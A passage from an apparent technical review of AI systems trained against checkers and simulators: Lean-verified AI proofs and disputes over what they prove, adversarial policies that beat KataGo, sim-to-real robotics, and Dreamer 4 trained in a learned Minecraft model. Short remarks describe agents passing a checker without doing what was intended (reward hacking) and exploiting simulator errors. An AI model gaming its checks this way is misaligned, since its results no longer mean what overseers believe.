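*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later Lean-based agents, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, OpenAI solved ten open problems in August 2026, each with a Lean proof, for about $2,000 of computing in total.

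In September, an OpenAI model solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Finding the solution took 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for a person to check.

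The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The published results cover roughly 9% of those problems, though OpenAI left out results it considered minor.

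About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He is concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority.

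The release shows what AI can now prove, but it is weaker evidence about Silver and Sutton's proposal. OpenAI did not name the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of its ability came from human text and how much from trial and error against a checker.

### What Lean certifies

A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of a proof against the basic rules of logic. The kernel could have bugs, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the nonprofit that develops Lean ran the Riemann proof through the checker and declared full confidence in it a day after the announcement.

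When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to read the statement and its definitions to check that it means what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a valid theorem, and someone who had ordinary subtraction in mind would have proved a statement they didn't intend.

The same thing can happen in research. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem did not match its accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*). In this case the result still holds, but the kernel and a reader of the paper would be checking different proofs, so neither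 check verifies both.

A more serious dispute concerns quantum physics. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, exists as a mathematical object, and described this as part of another million-dollar prize problem. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence. Such a proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but not that the limit has the properties physicists need. Woit points out that the official description of the problem excludes such proofs unless those properties are also proved. If he is right, the proof is valid but the prize question is still open.

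A prover that learns from Lean can therefore pass the checker without doing what was intended, as the arm that flipped its brick did. Lean also doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

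### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

An agent can have serious weaknesses after millions of games of Go, even though the simulator is perfect and nobody disputes what counts as winning. KataGo, a free Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it.

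The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. It trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas in normal self-play a program's search uses its own network to predict both players' moves.

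The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers then blocked early passes and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

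More search gave KataGo only limited protection against the attacker. Search is usually measured in visits, or steps of tree search, per move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

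The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the attacker is a poor Go player that human amateurs beat easily.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several other top Go programs the same way.

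### How the defences fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design less tied to local patterns on the board.

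| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Win rate of the attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

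The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't rank the defences, but attackers beat all of them. Every attack in the table uses some kind of ring. A different attack, which involves no ring, beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from making the recapture it needs.

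The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker, which won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096.

### What self-play leaves out

The training formula helps explain how such a gap can arise. Training reduces the average error over positions in the agent's own games, so errors in each type of position count in proportion to how often it occurs. If neither side ever builds a large ring, an error about rings adds nothing to the average, so training does not correct it. Searching deeper helps little, because the search uses the same network to decide which moves to explore. The simulator could have given KataGo the correct outcome of any ring position, but self-play samples only the positions that its own players reach.

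Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, both for this reason and because the weakness remained after the change of network. They haven't shown that another training method would avoid it. Sampling also can't be the whole explanation, since later versions of KataGo practised on many ring positions and still lost to slightly different rings, while a beginner can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation. So the network also generalises badly from the examples it trains on.

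Ordinary matches do not reveal this kind of weakness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents for a competitive card game. Agents that were nearly even against each other differed by 28 percentage points when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it, although the researchers trained only one such opponent per agent.

An exact simulator makes the search for weaknesses more conclusive. Because the rules are the same in the simulator and on a real board, a loss in one is a loss in the other, as Pelrine's games confirmed. Engineers who look for rare crashes in a driving simulator, by contrast, also have to check whether it modeled the crash accurately.

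Formal mathematics has another advantage over Go, because Lean checks every proof before anyone relies on it. AlphaProof may have blind spots as large as KataGo's, but they would lead to missing proofs rather than false ones. The rules of Go confirm only that a move is legal, so a blunder becomes clear only later, when the opponent captures KataGo's ring of stones.

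## Robots trained in physics simulators and moved to hardware

Unlike the rules of Go, the equations in a robot simulator only approximate the real system, so a policy can succeed in simulation and fail on the robot.

### What a physics simulator computes

Most robot simulators treat a robot as a set of rigid parts connected by joints. The program moves time forward in steps of a few milliseconds. At each step it adds up the forces from gravity, motors and contacts, works out the accelerations, and updates the velocity and position of each part.

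Contact is especially hard to simulate accurately. Where two shapes touch, the simulator computes a force that pushes them apart and a friction force along the surface. The usual simplified rule limits friction to μ times the pressing force, where μ is a fixed number for the two materials. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that real friction also varies with sliding speed and that real materials deform. They add that most simulators model motors as responding instantly, leave out the battery, and give sensors simple random errors. Real motors lag, battery voltage drops under load, and sensor errors change with motion, light and temperature. Even a short delay can matter, since a racing drone at 22 metres per second covers 88 centimetres in 40 milliseconds.

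Suppose a robot holds an object that weighs 1 newton (about 100 grams) between two fingers. If each finger presses with force N and the coefficient of friction is μ, the object stays up when 2μN is at least 1. The reward is 1 for holding the object, minus 0.1 for each newton of force N. In a simulator with μ = 0.5, the best policy presses with exactly 1 newton, which is just enough to hold the object, and scores 0.9. This leaves no margin for error, so if the real μ is 0.4, the fingers can support only 0.8 newtons and the object falls.

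Wrong masses in the simulator cause similar failures. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock away.

### Measuring, randomising, correcting and mixing

The most direct remedy is to measure the real system, which engineers call system identification. They send the same commands to the robot and the simulator, record both motions, and adjust the simulator's settings until the motions match as closely as possible. In the grip example, this would change μ from 0.5 to 0.4. This works only if some choice of settings makes the simulator's equations fit the robot. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) report that no settings fit the fingers of their robot hand.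 Their simulator moved the last two joints of each finger by roughly equal amounts, while the real joints bent one after the other. They had to add a simulated tendon and pulleys before they could fit the settings. Measurements also go out of date as parts wear.

Domain randomisation trains one policy on many versions of the simulator. Before each attempt, the program draws a list of settings λ, such as masses, friction and delays, from a distribution P. Training looks for the policy

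π* = argmax E[J(π, λ)], with λ drawn from P,

where J(π, λ) is the expected return of policy π in the simulator with settings λ, and E is the average over the draws.

In the grip example, let μ vary evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. A policy that presses with 1 newton now holds the object half the time and averages 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Pressing with 2 newtons always works and scores 0.8, so the policy learns to do that. It also holds the real object, but 1.25 newtons would have been enough and would have scored 0.875. The extra force is needed only for lower values of μ, and it could crush something fragile. Randomisation requires no exact measurement, but it assumes that the ranges cover the real system or come close, and wider ranges take longer to train on.

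A third approach, residual correction, fits a function to the simulator's errors and adds that function's output to the simulator's predictions. Engineers measure the errors by running the robot and subtracting the simulator's prediction from what happened. The correction can account for effects that no simulator setting describes, but it needs recordings of the situations the policy will meet because it is unreliable outside the situations recorded.

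Developers can also train on simulated and real data together. This is most common for policies that imitate demonstrations. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) minimises

L = α L(sim) + (1 − α) L(real),

where each L is the average error in reproducing the demonstrated actions and α is the share of training examples drawn from simulation. With 10,000 simulated demonstrations, 100 real ones and α = 0.9, the program draws each real demonstration about 11 times as often as each simulated one. *HyperSim* (2026) explains the aim as learning features that hold in both settings. The method still requires people to collect real demonstrations, and it doesn't help every policy. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), adding more simulated data to an even mix raised one model's success on two real tasks from 60% to 80% and from 30% to 50%. Another model stayed at zero on both tasks at every ratio.

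### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI's robot hand was an early test of the limits of randomisation. A standard program worked out which faces of a Rubik's Cube to turn, and the policy only had to move the fingers. Akkaya and colleagues trained the policy entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. Training took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other computers.

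They also automated the choice of ranges. Training began with a single simulator set to measured values. The program then repeatedly picked one setting, moved it to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with the true value of 9.8.

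The policy had a memory, so it could adapt to the version of the simulator it was in and had less need for caution. In simulated tests, it took about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube the first time and about 4 seconds after more practice. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, the next flip took longer again.

The team had the real hand scramble a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one. Using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces, the best policy completed at least half of a full scramble in six of ten trials and all of it in two. With cameras alone, the hand completed half a scramble in two trials and a full one in none. A policy trained with manually chosen ranges did not complete half a scramble in any trial.

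Simulated scores were misleading on an easier task, turning a plain block up to 50 times in a row. A policy trained with manually chosen randomisation ranges averaged 42.5 turns in simulation but 2.7 on the robot hand. One trained for the same time with automatically set ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the robot hand. The simulated test favoured the weaker policy because it used the same ranges as that policy's training. The gap between simulation and reality was even larger for the network that located the cube in camera images, when it was trained without randomisation. Its average error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

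### Swift and its 50 seconds of real flight

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone racer that relied on corrections instead of randomisation. Swift raced on a track with seven square gates and a 75-metre lap.

The policy was a small neural network. It received estimates of the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the relative positions of the next gate's corners, and its own previous command. It returned the total thrust and the rotation speed around each of three axes. The policy earned reward for progress towards the next gate, for keeping the gate in the camera's view and for smooth commands, and lost 5 points for a crash. Training used 100 simulated drones and 100 million steps, and took 50 minutes on one workstation.

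The simulator modelled the battery and the flight controller, and the team fitted its aerodynamics to data from flights on the race track. The simulator still had errors that mattered at racing speed, so the team flew the first policy for three runs, about 50 seconds in total, while motion-capture cameras around the track recorded the drone's true position.

The team found two kinds of error in these recordings. The drone's acceleration differed from the simulator's prediction in a mostly repeatable way, so the team corrected each prediction using the five most similar recorded moments. The drone's estimate of its own position drifted more randomly, because fast flight blurs the camera image. The team modeled this drift with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can generate many different but realistic drifts. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy for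 another 20 million steps. A second round of flights and corrections changed lap times by only about 0.02 seconds.

The team then compared Swift with other methods in simulation. Neither a policy trained without corrections nor one trained with randomisation could finish a lap once the test included realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors. Swift finished in every condition. The team acknowledges that the comparison favoured Swift because the other policies had no real data. When the team gave them the same model of sensor errors, they improved, but only Swift finished reliably.

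The real races are stronger evidence. Three champion pilots practised on the track for a week and flew drones of the same weight, shape and power as Swift's. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, and set the fastest race time by half a second. Its 15 wins in 25 races show that it flew at champion level, but not that it was the better racer, since an evenly matched pilot would win at least that many about 21% of the time. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, against about 220 for expert pilots, and had motion sensors that the pilots lacked, but the pilots' cameras had four times the frame rate of Swift's.

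Swift lost ten races. It hit the opponent in four, hit a gate in four and was slower in two. It had no information about the other drone, so it couldn't steer around its opponent or slow down to protect a lead. It also hadn't trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and fly on if the drone still works. Its vision system relied on the track looking as it did in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. The corrections depended on motion capture at the track, which a race organiser may not allow.

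### Races and matches since Swift

A drone-racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned motion capture and precise measurement of the track. A team from Delft won using wide randomisation (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026, *MonoRace*). Its drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, with a best time of 16.56 seconds for two laps.

The team's networks show a trade-off between speed and reliability. The fastest trained with some settings varied by only 15% to 20%. The most reliable trained with nearly all settings varied by 50% and completed 88% of its 43 flights, but its best time was over 23 seconds. Their rewards also differed, so randomisation explains only part of the gap.

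Simulated finishing times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator didn't properly model errors in the drone's vision. Several real crashes came from faults outside the simulated physics. Hard turns pushed the accelerometer beyond its 16 g limit, which corrupted the drone's estimate of its position, and a bent cable garbled camera images.

At the next championship, in January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim beat an AI drone from another team in a best-of-nine final, according to *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026). DroneDJ (2026) reports that the score was four wins each when the AI drone clipped a gate in the last race and failed to recover.

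Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, improved through repeated correction. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals (Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*). Between February and April 2026 it won matches against seven of eight professionals, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper*. Some of these matches were internal tests without outside umpires.

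Ace's simulator uses equations, plus learned corrections, for the ball's flight, its bounce on the table and its contact with the racket. Between the two sets of matches, Sony refitted the equations and corrections to data from real play and added shots by stronger players to the training. It also installed stronger motors, a larger neural network and faster ball detection, so the results don't show how much the better simulator contributed. As in the self-driving example Javed discussed, the method works, but people still have to repair the simulator.

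### Humanoids and hands in 2026

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that simulator training is already used in commercial walking robots, but that handling objects with fingers remains much harder. One likely reason is that a hand constantly makes and breaks contact, which simulators model poorly. To address the problem, the paper simulates touch sensors, calibrates how much torque each motor produces from its current, and randomises the motor properties that remain uncertain.

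For whole-body movement, *AGILE* (2026) reports that all five of its humanoid tasks, including standing up and dancing, worked on real robots. The team had no motion capture and judged success by watching, so the result shows that the robots can perform these movements but not how often they fail. During development, the main causes of failure were errors in the models of motors and contact, and policies that commanded motions real motors couldn't follow.

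In *HuGo* (2026), a language model wrote control programs for a Unitree G1 humanoid and refined them in simulation. The best of three programs for each task succeeded in 93.3% of 15 real trials on one task and 66.7% on another, close to the simulated rates. Success rates for some of the other programs fell more between simulation and the real robot.

*RESET* (2026) refined control programs in simulation, then ran them unchanged on four robots. The three with fixed bases succeeded in 88% of 240 trials. The fourth, the G1, succeeded in 33% of 40 trials, compared with 84% on the same tasks in simulation.

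*DexSim2Real* (2026) compared two methods for a dexterous hand, the first of which was plain randomisation. In the second, an AI model adjusts the randomisation ranges to make the simulation look more realistic, and the policy uses several kinds of sensor.

| Robot and task | Success in simulation | Success on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| xTrainer arms, eight tasks (*RESET*) | 97% | 91% |
| ARX LIFT2 arms, eight tasks (*RESET*) | 80% | 76% |
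| Unitree G1 humanoid, four tasks (*RESET*) | 84% | 33% |
| Hand, pick and place, plain randomisation (*DexSim2Real*) | 93.2% | 71.5% |
| Hand, pick and place, adjusted ranges (*DexSim2Real*) | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| Hand, turning an object, plain randomisation (*DexSim2Real*) | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Hand, turning an object, adjusted ranges (*DexSim2Real*) | 81.4% | 71.2% |

The gap between performance in simulation and on hardware depends heavily on the robot and the type of contact. Nine grasping policies in *HANDFUL* (2026) all did well in simulation, averaging 94.7%, but their results on the real hand varied widely. Performance dropped less for the policies with more stable contact.

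Simulated scores can be too low as well as too high. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), policies often did better on the robot than in simulation, because heavy randomisation had made the simulated test harder than reality. Other policies in the same study scored well in simulation but failed on hardware.

### Learning on the robot itself

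Training on hardware avoids the sim-to-real gap, but every attempt runs in real time. Lampe and colleagues' stacking robots needed up to 2,200 robot-hours. Newer methods have cut that time sharply for short tasks, often by starting from demonstrations or a pre-trained policy.

In *Event2Reward* (2026), robot arms trained for 30 minutes on precise insertion tasks, such as plugging in a connector, and then succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.8% for a rival method of computing rewards. On three other tasks, where training started from a pre-trained policy, the success rates were 90.0% and 81.7%, respectively. The reward came from a neural network that estimates progress, so the robot can still learn the wrong thing if that estimate is wrong, even though the physics is real.

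Learning on hardware can also improve on imitation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a small NAO humanoid learned to dribble a ball into a goal. The best method scored nine goals during training, while a policy that only imitated scored none. In a later test, the trained robot scored five goals within ten minutes.

Adding robots shortens training but doesn't necessarily reduce the total robot-hours. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents wrote and tuned the programs that trained the robots. One robot took more than 1.5 hours to become nearly perfect at inserting a pin, and eight robots took about 40 minutes. The eight robots therefore used about 5.3 robot-hours, more than three times the single robot's total if that robot took only slightly more than 1.5 hours.

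Practice on real hardware also can't overcome the limits of the robot's body and sensors. *HELP* (2026) repeatedly retrained policies on data from their own attempts and raised success on most tasks, but the success rate for opening a refrigerator stalled at 80%, probably because of the camera's viewpoint and the robot's mechanics.

Most of these tasks are short, and a failed attempt does far less damage than a drone crash. Time alone would have made it impractical to train the Rubik's cube policy on real hands, since even 100 of them working without a break would need 130 years to match its practice in simulation.

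## Dreamer 4, an agent trained inside a learned video model

Engineers wrote the equations in these robot simulators by hand and repaired them when a policy failed. A world model learns its dynamics from recordings instead. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used one to train Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft. Players of this video game explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and craft tools. Dreamer 4 trains without playing the game itself, by practising inside a neural network that generates video of the game, frame by frame, in response to the agent's key presses and mouse movements.

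The agent's goal is to mine a diamond in Minecraft. A player has to chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, smelt the ore in a furnace, and make an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second. Hafner and colleagues did not let the agent practice in the game because they want a method that also suits robots, and running a half-trained policy on a robot is often unsafe.

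### How the video model works

The recordings are 2,541 hours of play by contractors, which OpenAI collected for an earlier project. They include the video, every key press and mouse movement, and a log of events such as crafting a pickaxe.

A network called the tokenizer compresses the video. A frame of 640 by 360 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, holds 691,200 numbers. The tokenizer reduces these to 8,192, and a decoder can redraw the picture from them. During training, the researchers hide a random share of each image, up to 90%, and the network has to fill in the missing parts. They found that this made the generated videos more spatially consistent.

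A larger network, the dynamics model, predicts the next compressed frame from the actions and up to 192 earlier frames, or 9.6 seconds. It learns by removing noise. Let x₁ be a compressed frame from the recordings and x₀ a list of random numbers of the same length. Training mixes them into

x(τ) = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a clean frame). The network learns to recover x₁ from this mixture, the earlier frames and the actions. To generate a new frame, the program starts from pure noise and cleans it in four passes. Diffusion models, as networks of this type are called, typically need 64 or more. Dreamer 4 needs fewer because its network also learns to take one large step that ends where two smaller ones would. It generates 21 frames per second on a single graphics processor, slightly faster than the game runs.

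A person tested the model by trying 16 Minecraft tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. In the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, the player completed five, partly because the model soon generated large structures that nobody had built. The test is small, but it measures whether the video responds correctly to actions, which an agent needs more than sharp pictures.

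The model can learn mostly from video without recorded actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, accuracy improved 85% as much as it did with all the actions on one measure, and 100% as much on another. This is promising because the internet is full of such video. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that no source of physical data other than internet video is currently diverse enough. Hafner and colleagues leave training on general internet video to future work.

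### Practice in imagination

The researchers next add small output networks, called heads, to the dynamics model. The policy head learns to imitate the recorded players. The reward head learns from the event log to predict whether the player has just completed the current task. The 20 tasks range from mining a log to mining a diamond.

Two precautions keep the video model from predicting success too often. The policy and reward heads receive the current task as an input, but the part that predicts video does not, so it can't learn to show a diamond just because the task is to get one. The video-predicting part also trains on a random sample of footage, whereas the policy head imitates only clips in which players succeeded.

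In the last stage, the researchers freeze the video model and let the policy act inside it. They call this imagination training. Each practice run, or rollout, starts from a moment in the recordings. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the next frame, and the reward head scores it. A value head estimates the discounted reward that would follow after the rollout ends. In the simplest version, the estimated return from a rollout of H steps is

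r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴴv,

where v is the value head's estimate at the last frame. Dreamer 4 uses a weighted average of such estimates for different lengths. Training makes an action more likely if its return is at least as high as the value head predicted, and less likely otherwise.

A penalty keeps the policy close to human play. It equals 0.3 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)),

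where π(a) is the probability that the new policy gives to action a and π₀(a) is the probability from a frozen copy of the imitating policy. Suppose the imitator chose an action 10% of the time. Raising this to 60%, and shrinking the other probabilities in proportion, costs about 0.23. If the imitator chose the action only 0.1% of the time, raising it to 60% costs about 1.04. The policy can therefore learn to prefer something that people did occasionally, but it is unlikely to adopt something they almost never did. Staying close to human play also gives it less opportunity to seek out errors in the video model.

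### The diamond test

Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 gives it an effective horizon of about 333 frames, or 17 seconds. A reward one minute away counts less than 3% as much as an immediate one, so the agent can't learn a 20-minute plan from the diamond reward alone. In the test, the researchers therefore guide it through a fixed list of 25 steps, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds.

Each agent played 1,000 hour-long games in the real Minecraft, starting each one with no items in a new random world. The table shows the percentage of games in which each agent obtained each item. All the agents except Dreamer 4 only imitate people. VPT (Video PreTraining) is an earlier agent from OpenAI. Of the other three imitators, one started from Dreamer 4's video model, one from Google's image-and-text model Gemma 3, and one from an untrained network.

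| Item | Dreamer 4 | Imitation from video model | Imitation from Gemma 3 | Imitation from scratch | VPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 65.3 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 4.7 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 52.6 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
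| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Dreamer 4 found a diamond in seven games, and the imitators found none. If Dreamer 4 and the best imitator were equally good, the chance that all seven successes would be Dreamer 4's is 1 in 128, so the difference is probably real. But Dreamer 4 found a diamond in only about 2% of the 290 games in which it made an iron pickaxe, so it still mostly hasn't learned the last step.

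VPT used the contractors' recordings to train a network that guesses a player's actions from video. OpenAI used this network to label 270,000 hours of YouTube footage with actions, then trained a policy to imitate them. Dreamer 4 did much better with about a hundredth of the data, but the comparison favours it because VPT received no list of steps. Hafner and colleagues also trained an imitator from scratch without the list. It made a stone pickaxe in 8.8% of games, compared with 0% for VPT and 53.8% for the same method with the list.

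Dreamer 4 mined diamonds without any practice in the game. Other agents had already mined them, but by practising in the game. VPT did so after a further 194,000 hours of reinforcement learning. Dreamer 3, the previous version of Dreamer, needed about 1,400 hours and no human recordings, though it had a simplified way to craft items.

### What it learned beyond human play

Dreamer 4 had a 29.0% success rate for iron pickaxes, compared with 16.9% for the imitator that started from the same video model but didn't practice. Counting only successful games, the average time to make one fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Practice made almost no difference to the early items, which the imitator already obtained nearly every time.

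Learning to predict video helped even more than practice. An imitator trained from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of games, while one built on the video model made it in 16.9%. The list of steps mattered at least as much, since without it the second imitator's success rate fell to 0.1%.

Dreamer 4 became faster and more reliable than an agent that only copied its human examples, but at things people had already done. It didn't discover a new way to reach diamonds, and it remains far worse at finding them than an experienced player. AlphaZero could surpass human play because the rules of the game determined who had won, whereas Dreamer 4's reward during practice is a prediction, which the reward head learned from recordings of people. It isn't a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense, because no program measures what the action would have done in the game. The information from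 outside the model came from the recordings, before practice began, and the 1,000 test games checked the result.

### How small errors grow

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's predicted return. A similar argument bounds how far a generated sequence can drift from the real one when both follow the same actions.

Let d be the distance between the model's predicted state and the true state. Suppose the model makes an error of at most e in each step, and the real dynamics multiply any existing difference by at most L. After one more step, the distance is at most Ld + e, where Ld comes from the old error and e from the new one. Starting from d = 0, the bound is e after one step, e + Le after two, and e + Le + L²e after three. After H steps, the sum is

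e(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1),

or He when L = 1.

A marble in a bowl has L below 1, because it settles at the bottom wherever it starts. Billiard balls have L above 1, because each collision magnifies a small difference in angle. With an error per step of e = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is about 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1 and 11.6 for L = 1.1. Halving e halves each bound, but lowering L from 1.1 to 1 reduces the bound by a factor of 23.

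The bound assumes that the model stays equally accurate on frames that contain its own errors. In practice, a slightly wrong frame is unlike the frames in the recordings, so the next prediction is likely to be worse. Drift can then speed up even if the real dynamics are stable.

### How Dreamer 4 limits the errors

Dreamer 4 predicts the clean frame x₁, whereas many diffusion models predict a velocity, x₁ − x₀, which points from the noise x₀ to the clean frame. The velocity contains the noise, so a network that predicts it has to output a lot of fine, irregular detail. Hafner and colleagues suspect that small mistakes in this detail build up from frame to frame.

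They tested this choice on generated videos of about 20 seconds, scoring how much the videos differed from real footage (lower is better). Changing only what the network predicts barely lowered the score, from 329 to 326. Also measuring the training error on clean frames lowered it to 151, and giving more weight to the less noisy examples lowered it to 102. The finished model scored 57, compared with 124 for the same design with velocities.

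The program also adds a little noise to the earlier frames before it generates the next one. During training, each frame gets its own random noise level, so the model learns to work from imperfect earlier frames. The added noise hides small flaws and should make the next frame depend less on them. Hafner and colleagues don't report how much this step contributes.

The value head also limits errors by replacing the rest of a long rollout with a single estimate. The agent can then learn from short stretches of video without generating the whole game, but any error in the estimate carries over into the policy's training.

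### Short rollouts and long ones

Janner and colleagues were already starting simulations from recorded moments in 2019. In their method, called branched rollouts, a program picks many real situations from the data and simulates a few steps from each. With e = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the error bound is 11.6 for one 50-step rollout, but 0.06 for each of ten 5-step rollouts. The short rollouts can still cover the whole task because they begin at different points in it.

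In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) found that short rollouts can also do harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value estimate is weighted by 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.13 after 200, so a short rollout passes on nearly all of any overestimate. Most methods that learn from fixed recordings limit overestimates by penalising actions that the recordings don't cover. Ni and colleagues removed the penalty and used long rollouts instead.

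Researchers trained 100 small world models of simulated robots and ended a rollout when the models' predictions disagreed more than they did anywhere in the recordings. Rollouts typically lasted between 64 and 512 steps. When a stricter limit on disagreement cut them to about ten steps or fewer, the average score on 12 datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert.

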